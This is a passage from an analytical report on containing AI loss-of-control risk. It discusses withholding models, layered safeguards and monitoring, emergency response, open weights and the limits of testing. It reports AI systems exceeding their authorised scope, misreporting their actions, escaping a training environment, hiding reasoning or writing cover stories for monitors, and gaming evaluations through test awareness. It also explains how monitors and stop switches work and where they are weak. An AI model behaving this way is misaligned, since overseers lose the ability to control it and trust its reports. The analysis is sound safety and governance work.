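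It is also unclear exactly when the largest run went ahead. OpenAI paused training again in September, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI barred internet access and fixed weaknesses that its own AI agents had found. Internal use of the most advanced models also resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reuters does not connect the restart with the run that had been on hold since August. That run probably began in October or soon after, since OpenAI announced in mid-November that METR would look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run.

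### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond what its instructions allow when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in its public version. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent of cases.

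Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other measured how it reported what it had done.

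Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough. It used outside tools and services and took actions beyond its task without asking permission. It also tried to hide what it had and hadn't done. These faults make each other worse, because operators rely on an agent's report to find out whether it has exceeded its task. If the grid agent changed a setting outside its task and left this out of its log, the operators might discover the change only when something failed.

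OpenAI presented the cancellation as a company decision, and Jain explained it publicly. The guidelines OpenAI published the same day give senior leaders a veto over training runs, not over releases. The faults also fall outside the dangerous capabilities that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks, which are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. So OpenAI seems to have cancelled the model on its own judgement, without a written threshold that required it to.

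The case is fairly good evidence that a leading developer will hold back a valuable model at a late stage. GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at working without human help, and OpenAI might have announced it at its developer conference the next day. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a strong product to offer. A company with nothing else to sell would find this decision much harder.

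The case also shows that a good test result can quickly go out of date. Within a month of launching a model that scored 0 per cent on a test of exceeding its authority, OpenAI had a newer version that it considered worse in this respect. The first result therefore did not apply to the Astra models in general.

Comparing a new model with the last one should stop misbehaviour from becoming more common, but it also fails to account for the greater harm a more capable model can do each time it misbehaves. If a new model exceeds its authority half as often as its predecessor but does three times as much damage each time, it passes the comparison even though the expected damage rises by half.

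The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, is dated 17 November. OpenAI recommends the model for users' hardest projects in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The security startup Gray Swan included the model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of any model on the tracker. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent.

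This is encouraging, since a better-behaved model seems to have reached the market after a short delay. It doesn't show that the cancellation caused the improvement, which would require a figure for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same scenarios. A rate of 0.8 per cent is also low but not negligible. A grid agent that carried out 300 tasks a day and cheated at that rate would cheat two or three times a day, although ordinary tasks may prompt cheating less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

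### The companies' own rules

Companies have also written rules for when they may not release a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked capability. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

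One clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and the clause makes its requirements depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

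Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, used to commit the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. It now commits to delaying development mainly when it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer point to a threshold at which it must. In August, while OpenAI paused, Anthropic maintained that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

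Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before launching it to the public. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal power over releases. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or keeping it off the market. Each company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Act behind the Code is binding, and in August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect models due for release, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

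California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report serious safety incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. Its main effect on withholding is indirect, because a company that promises in its framework to stop at some threshold, and then doesn't, may be breaking the law.

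The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Forlini reports that, according to experts who spoke to Fortune, the computing needed just to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter anybody. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than one with a clear threshold.

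New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

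| Rule | Legal force | Can an outside body block a release? | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary, but California can penalise a company that breaks its published framework | No | Covers major agents that only the company uses; Critical safeguards apply during development |
| Anthropic's policy | The same | No | The company's public risk reports cover it |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The same | No | Review of large-scale use, for models that could greatly accelerate AI research |
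| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act binds; the Code is voluntary | Yes, within the EU market | Covers the development of models meant for the market; doubtful for models a company never releases |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No | Companies must assess the risk and send summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | No | Largely follows California |

If a company in California decides that a model is safe enough, neither state law lets an official overrule it. The EU can keep a model out of its own market, which is a considerable threat because the market is large. But the developer could still use the model at home or release it elsewhere, and a grid operator in Texas could install it.

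### How can anyone know which system to withhold?

Stix and colleagues doubt this response mainly because it seems to require foresight that they think nobody has. If engineers can't predict which agent will malfunction disastrously, they can't know which one to withhold. A company might reject ten harmless agents and install the eleventh, which causes the blackout.

A rule can withhold deployment by default, so that nobody has to pick out the dangerous agent in advance. Medicines regulators don't need to know which new drugs are harmful, because no new drug goes on sale until there is good evidence for it. A rule for the grid could likewise forbid any agent to switch power stations on or off until its owner had presented an adequate safety case. In August, OpenAI similarly tightened security because it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

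Even when withholding is the default, somebody must still decide whether the evidence is good enough, and may decide wrongly. Suppose that one in a hundred agents is dangerous, and that reviewers reject 90 per cent of the dangerous agents and 30 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 agents, they would reject 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 297 of the 990 safe ones. They would approve the other 694, including one dangerous agent.

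The review has reduced the share of dangerous agents in use from one in 100 to about one in 700, without anyone predicting a particular disaster, but the reviewers have turned away about 33 safe agents for every dangerous one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a disaster would be. It probably is for an agent that could cause a long power shortage, and clearly isn't for one that sorts holiday photographs, so a default rule makes most sense in the Playbook's high-stakes contexts.

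The reviewers must also be able to recognise some of the dangerous agents. If they cannot detect the faults at all, they will reject dangerous agents no more often than safe ones. The share of dangerous agents in use then stays at one in 100, however many they reject, and the only benefit is fewer agents overall. GPT-6.1 Astra was in a sense an easy case, because its faults showed up in tests. A model that behaved well until it had real authority would be more dangerous and more likely to pass review.

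A default rule needs a trigger too. If it applied to every small update, companies would spend most of their time waiting for reviews. If only major new models were covered, a version whose number suggested a minor update, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did, might be released without review. Training compute is easy to measure, but it doesn't show what a deployer connects the model to. For the grid, the better trigger is probably a proposal to give an agent more authority, whatever model it runs on. That puts much of the responsibility on the utility and its regulator, who may know far less about the model than its developer does.

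Waiting can also make some faults harder to find. Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the strange tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 because people outside OpenAI could use those models. When a company withholds a model entirely, only its own staff and a few invited evaluators can look for problems, which lowers the chance r that a year of waiting will reveal anything. Releasing a model in stages is a reasonable compromise because more people can look for problems, and the developer can still withdraw the model if it has kept the weights private.

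### Models that stay inside the company

Unlike a utility that declines to install an agent, a developer that cancels a release may still use the model every day. Its researchers may give the model access to source code, computing clusters and the training of its successors. AI research is one of the Playbook's high-stakes contexts, so restricting a model to internal use can prevent millions of fairly harmless uses while allowing the most dangerous one.

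The Hugging Face attack and the September escape both involved unreleased models, so a rule that restricted only releases would not have prevented either.

By late November, some people inside the companies wanted to withhold far more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

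Some employees and outside researchers wanted to stop releasing the most advanced models and keep them for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Some believed that researchers could still solve the technical problems, but several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Because the sources are anonymous, a reader can't tell how many employees hold these views or how close the sources are to the models in question. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the replies Mills quotes don't dispute the main point. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. Anthropic had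 delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's answer seems right, and it counts against the plan to reserve the best models for internal use. That plan would reduce misuse by the public and prevent harm from careless customers, but it would leave much of the risk of loss of control. It would also give a few companies exclusive use of the most powerful systems, and everyone else would know very little about them. A released model at least comes with public test results and many independent users.

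Companies would find it hard to stop using such models themselves. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Some insiders suggest that companies could sell what their models produce in science, mathematics and business without giving customers direct access to the models. A company that did this would earn money from a withheld model and so have less reason to switch it off.

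Developers have begun to say more about internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6.2 each have a section on it, and California requires companies to report on it to the state. But a system card appears when a model is released, by which time the company may have been using it for months, and a model that is never released may never have one. A rule that properly covered internal use would have to apply from the first time a company gives a new model tools and access to its own systems. OpenAI's pauses came closest to this, because they stopped some training and internal use as well as delaying releases.

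Even then, the company must run the model to test it, and OpenAI required smaller training runs and evaluations before it would continue with its largest run. A developer can withhold a model from the public indefinitely, but if it still wants to learn whether the model is safe, it needs a way to contain the model during testing.

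## The third response: containment through layered safeguards

Containment means keeping a system's effects within bounds set by its operators. A developer testing a withheld model needs containment for a few months, but Stix and colleagues think society will need it for as long as highly capable systems run. They doubt that people will do without such systems or can rule out faults in them, so the aim is to keep enough protections that one catches a fault before it becomes a disaster.

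One advantage of this response is that some safeguards work without anyone knowing what is wrong with the system. If a separate device stops the grid agent from shifting more than 5 per cent of supply in an hour, it blocks a larger command whether the agent is misaligned, has misread a sensor or is obeying a saboteur. Several imperfect safeguards can also be much better than one. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous command in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a thousand will get past all three. Meanwhile, the company benefits from the agent and learns how it behaves in real use.

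The company still has to show that the safeguards work. This should be easier than showing that the agent will never fail, at least when the safeguard is a device with one fixed limit. It is harder when the safeguard is itself an AI system, as many monitors are.

### The five levels of nuclear safety

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how it developed in the nuclear industry. Designers first put several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. They found that these needed protection too, so they added cautious design, systems to control the plant's operation, and safety systems for accidents. After a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, designers planned more seriously for several systems failing at once. The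 Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew attention to weak regulation and to emergency planning outside the plant.

The result was five levels of defence, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses them. They could apply to the grid agent as follows:

| Level | At a nuclear power station | For the grid agent |
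|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevention | Cautious design; high quality in construction and operation | Training and testing for good behaviour; no more access than the job needs |
| 2. Control of abnormal operation | Systems that detect a deviation and correct it | Monitors that flag odd commands; operators who reverse them |
| 3. Control of accidents | Safety systems for accidents the designers foresaw | A device that blocks large shifts in supply; automatic disconnection of the agent |
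| 4. Limiting severe accidents | Extra measures to stop a severe accident from getting worse | Splitting the grid into separate sections; shutting down the computers the agent runs on |
| 5. Emergency response | Plans to protect people outside the plant | Backup power for hospitals; a national plan for a long blackout |

Prevention has priority because it is generally more effective and more predictable than dealing with a plant that has already left its normal state. But the IAEA group adds that nobody can guarantee an accident will stay within the limits the designers planned for, which is why the last two levels exist. In later advice on small reactors, the group called for improvements in both preventing and limiting accidents.

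The nuclear rule most worth copying is that a plant shouldn't run when any level is missing. If the grid company's monitors break down one night, it should switch the agent off, even though the other four levels are working. So the company must always be able to run the grid without the agent. Keeping that ability is expensive, and a company that installed the agent to save on night staff will be tempted to give it up.

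The comparison with nuclear power is too favourable to AI in two ways. A misaligned agent might look for weaknesses in its safety systems, which a reactor doesn't do. Reactor accidents also tend to be slower. Studies of severe accidents found that staff usually have a substantial period after the first failure in which they can still save the core. A blackout can spread in seconds, so containing a grid agent has to rely more on automatic limits.

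### The Playbook's list of safeguards

Stix and colleagues propose six kinds of safeguard for holding loss of control in suspension. Three are matters of governance:

- Concrete threat modelling, which means working out in detail how a particular system could cause loss of control.
- Policies that describe which deployments are acceptable.
- Emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect.

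The other three are technical:

- Rigorous testing before deployment, based on the threat models for that setting.
- Control measures that limit what the system can affect.
- Close monitoring, by people and by other AI systems.

Many of these safeguards depend on threat modelling. Suppose the grid company realises that its agent could cause a blackout through many small shifts in supply, each within the hourly limit. Testers can then try this on a copy of the control system, engineers can add a daily limit, and the monitor can keep a running total. If nobody has thought of it, the tests, limits and monitor may all fail to catch it.

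The list is strongest on the first three of the five nuclear levels. It is weakest on the fourth, when an AI system is already out of control and people are trying to keep the damage from spreading. An emergency plan could cover this, but it would need to specify which connections to cut and which machines to shut down, as well as whom to call.

### OpenAI's arrangement of November 2026

OpenAI described its layered safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company combines four protections. It trains models to behave as intended (alignment) and restricts the files, tools and networks they can reach (isolation). It also uses filters to block dangerous requests and actions, and monitors models so that staff can investigate and intervene. If one protection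 fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or at least alert somebody.

The balance between these protections changes as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
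| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI writes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it surrounds each model with three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. OpenAI also monitors everything its most advanced research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.

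OpenAI gives several reasons for being strictest at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training, and nobody looks at most of their actions individually. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than ordinary use does. OpenAI cites a team of 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

In the next stage, employees use the model for real work outside the isolated environment. Before this begins, OpenAI tests how well the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Detection is easier when a model that intends to cheat writes this out in its reasoning. Some tests replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would act in the same situations. By default, employees who program with the company's Codex tool must use an automatic reviewer, which sends risky actions back to them. Monitoring focuses particularly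 on attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

Public release brings many more users, including some who want to use the model to do harm. OpenAI runs further tests, looks again at the alerts from internal use, and has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, AI agents and people search for signs of misuse or misaligned behaviour, sometimes across several accounts. Only vetted specialists get access to the strongest abilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

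EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. That is to OpenAI's credit, since the July attack on Hugging Face had shown that isolation alone was not enough.

The move from research to internal use seems the weakest point. OpenAI doesn't trust alignment to prevent harm during research, but it relies on alignment much more in internal use, when the model also gets access to the source code and systems the company uses to build later models. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Monitoring continues, but OpenAI decides whether to end the isolation largely by testing how the model behaves. So this form of containment only postpones the need for advance assurance until the model leaves isolation.

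### How quickly can people stop a model?

Monitoring prevents a disaster only if people, or an automatic system, can act on an alert in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible.

OpenAI has published an exact number only for the last step on the left. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay arises because those computers store the permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models stop too.

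Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under these rules a dangerous model could run for about an hour.

In September, when an agent in training got limited access to the internet, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported the delay as US lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches". A faster switch would have helped little if most of that time went on deciding whether to use it. The automatic pause is probably the more important improvement,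 because it stops the work without waiting for anyone to decide.

Stopping automatically suits research, where little outside the experiment depends on the model. It would be riskier on the grid, because if the agent stopped whenever its monitor failed, nothing would balance supply and demand until an operator or a simpler program took over. The company would have to set up and test this fallback before it could safely install an automatic switch.

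### The price of monitoring

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The monitoring works in stages to save computing. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems. These examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat the safeguards.

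eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as devoting a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing other models, which overstates it. For every 100 units of computing that run a monitored model, the monitor uses another 20, or a sixth of the combined total. Computing spent on anything else, such as pre-training, doesn't add to the bill. OpenAI has told reporters that it will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

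The total has presumably risen since then because OpenAI now monitors more. In August it required the new system mainly for training and tests in which capable models used tools. By November it was monitoring all internal use of tools and most other uses of its leading models.

An extra 20 per cent in computing costs seems small for a system that could do grave harm. If the grid agent used £1 million of computing a year, similar monitoring would add £200,000, far less than a long power shortage would cost. Staff may be the larger expense. Suppose the agent issues 300 commands a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Operators would have to investigate about 1,100 false alarms a year, and might well have stopped taking alarms seriously by the time a real emergency occurred.

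### Emergency response

Nuclear planners prepare for emergencies even when they trust their reactors. The IAEA's position is that a country needs plans for outside the plant even if it expects the earlier levels of protection to work. Greenpeace's *India's Nuclear Disaster Plans, Out-Dated and Inadequate* (2016) quotes this position in criticising India's preparations.

Preparations for an AI emergency are much less advanced. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found gaps at every step. Detection depends mainly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards with little independent checking, so a government might learn of an emergency only when a company chose to report it. There is also no agreement on which abilities could lead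 to loss of control or what the best warning signs are.

It is also unclear who decides that an incident has become an emergency. Developers' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. A plan like the one in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is hard to apply in the first hour because it depends on whether people can still regain control, and nobody may know that yet.

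Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also want governments to consider compulsory incident reports and to protect employees who raise concerns. California and New York have since passed laws on incident reports. These reports help officials learn from an incident, but a report filed at New York's 72-hour limit would arrive too late to help stop a blackout.

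The power to shut a system down belongs first to whoever runs it. The grid company can disconnect the agent from its control network. If the underlying model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can stop it there, but that might also cut off hospitals and banks that use the same model. A government could order either company to act, but it would need to know whom to call and have the legal authority to accept the resulting damage. These decisions are hard to improvise during an emergency.

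If the agent has already taken over other computers, disconnecting it from the control network may achieve little. Somani and colleagues warn that containment could fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They consider firewalls and similar tools essential but possibly insufficient. They therefore recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and that governments track large computing resources. Tracking could at least help officials identify where a system might be running.

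### Can containment last for ever?

Stix and colleagues want to keep loss of control in "perennial" suspension. Safeguards that leave the same small risk every year can't achieve this, because failure is then certain in the long run. The safeguards would have to keep improving while the systems they contain became more capable.

Safeguards and the systems behind them need to be reassessed after important changes, since safeguards that contain one model may not contain its successor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessments throughout a model's life, including after release. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities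 or new connections increase the risk. The second rule matters more because six months is a long time in this field; OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months.

Staff change too, and their attention fades. The engineers who installed the grid company's safeguards will eventually leave, and their successors may not know why a limit is set at 5 per cent. After ten years without an incident, a manager looking for savings may cut a safeguard that costs money every month and has never visibly done anything. The IAEA group counts quality assurance and safety culture among the conditions for all five levels, partly because equipment alone can't protect a plant from such decisions.

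Years without an accident are poor evidence that the safeguards work. For example, the agent at one grid company might issue ten dangerous commands a year, with safeguards that have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. That company has about a 90 per cent chance of a year without an accident. At a second company, the safeguards don't work at all, but the agent issues no dangerous commands, so the chance is 100 per cent. If neither company has an accident, it's impossible to tell from their accident records which one has working safeguards. The second company will discover that its safeguards don't work when it installs a new model that issues dangerous commands.

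A company can distinguish the two cases by recording the dangerous commands that its safeguards stop and by testing the safeguards deliberately. If a device blocks all 300 dangerous commands in drills, the company can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time against commands of that kind. OpenAI's practice of having its own models attack its barriers serves the same purpose. The company needs to repeat such drills after every important change, and they provide little evidence about attacks that neither the testers nor their models have thought of. But they make indefinite containment a more reasonable aim, since the company only has to justify running the system until the next review, and can switch it off if it fails.

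### Weights that anyone can download

A company can switch off only the copies of a model that it controls. OpenAI's barriers, monitors and 35-second switch all run on OpenAI's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without these protections. The published model keeps its alignment training, but users can weaken or remove it by retraining the model.

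The 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that safety researchers have largely neglected this problem. Most research on controlling AI assumes that the operator wants to keep control and will take basic precautions. Millions of people could run an open model, and some would take no precautions. If a single uncontrolled system could do worldwide damage, it wouldn't matter much how careful the other operators were.

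The essay reports that most researchers asked about this in August 2024 were less worried about open models than about those inside the leading companies. They usually replied that the most capable models are closed, so the leading companies will encounter the danger first, giving the world time to stop the release of open models with the same abilities.

The essay raises several objections to this reply. A company might keep a serious incident secret, and experts might disagree about whether it was serious. Even if one company gave a warning, others might continue to publish weights, and a single capable open model would create the risk. A law against publication would have to apply almost everywhere, and governments might have little time to agree on it. The essay cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models lagged behind the best closed ones by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months.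 Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta shared a model with selected researchers, and within a week anyone could download it. The essay does not advocate a ban, and enforcing one might require surveillance that few people would accept.

Events in 2026 support the first half of the researchers' reply better than the second. OpenAI had a serious incident with closed models before anything comparable was known to have happened with open ones, and within two months it published a report calling the incident a "warning shot". But in late 2026 the best open models were still only some months behind, so developers had evidently not stopped publishing them.

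A better reply is that the time could be used to strengthen whatever an uncontrolled model might attack. The device that limits sudden shifts in supply protects the grid against any model, including one that a stranger runs at home. Backup generators and emergency plans help in the same way. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Defenders with the best closed models could therefore find and repair weaknesses before open models can exploit them.

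This reply is fairly persuasive for a bounded loss of control, provided that small utilities and hospitals get the help as well as large companies. It is much less persuasive for a strict loss, where one failure anywhere might be final and nobody could list every target in advance. For models that capable, the essay's title still seems accurate. Nobody can reliably contain them once their weights are published, so every developer with such a model would have to keep the weights private.

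## What can testing before release show?

All three responses rely on tests. A utility that restricts its agent to giving advice wants to know whether the agent could bypass the restriction. A developer uses test results to help decide whether to withhold a model, and engineers run drills to check the safeguards that contain one. Tests can find faults, including the ones that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. When tests find none, defenders of assurance treat the result as a large part of the case for release. Doubters reply that no feasible amount of testing can show that the risk of a disaster is low enough.

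### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it gets through n test tasks without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ,

which falls to 5 per cent when p × n is about 3. So if testers see no failures in n trials, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below

3/n.

If a safety device works in all of 300 drills, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If it failed more often, at least 95 out of 100 such sets of 300 drills would include a failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to chatbots. If a behaviour occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

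| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Even at that rate, an agent given a billion tasks a day could fail a thousand times a day. Most of those failures would probably be harmless, but if one in a thousand were serious, there would be about one serious failure a day.

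Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 of them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not measure failure rates as low as life-critical software requires. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), noted that if engineers know only that a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of lasting another thousand. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that it helps but is not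 enough to establish such low failure rates.

Aircraft rely on software anyway, because regulators also have evidence from its design. AI developers have much less evidence of this kind, so they have to rely more on tests.

### Why the trials must resemble real use

AI developers do have one great advantage in that their trials are cheap and can run in parallel. If the grid agent issues 300 commands a day, one copy would take about 27 years to issue 3 million. A thousand copies in simulated control rooms would take ten days. Even 3 billion hours of testing would take 100,000 copies only about three and a half years, or a few months if the simulation ran ten times faster than real time.

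Making the trials representative is much harder. The 3/n rule applies only to the mix of situations from which the testers drew their trials. If one in a thousand of the agent's real decisions falls during an ice storm, but the simulation contains no ice storms, the agent could pass 3 million trials and still get all of those decisions wrong. Its failure rate in real use would then be one in a thousand. Running the same thousand scenarios 3,000 times each would also reveal little about any other scenario.

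Many safety tests are deliberately unrepresentative. Testers choose difficult or hostile prompts because these are more likely to reveal faults, but this makes it hard to estimate how often the faults will occur. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may change its behaviour as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, cites a February 2026 warning from Bengio and colleagues that models were more often telling tests from real use and finding loopholes in tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will reduce the statistical uncertainty in the result but still won't show how the model behaves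 in real use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which reports on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Other measurements give lower figures, partly because they count different things. In April, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about shutdown and high autonomy, which matter most for loss of control.

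For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43 per cent, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair because a model might notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

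Tests of ability can also mislead when a model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model that was supposed to search the web for obscure facts recognised the benchmark and obtained the answers directly. In those cases, its score was a poor measure of how well it could search.

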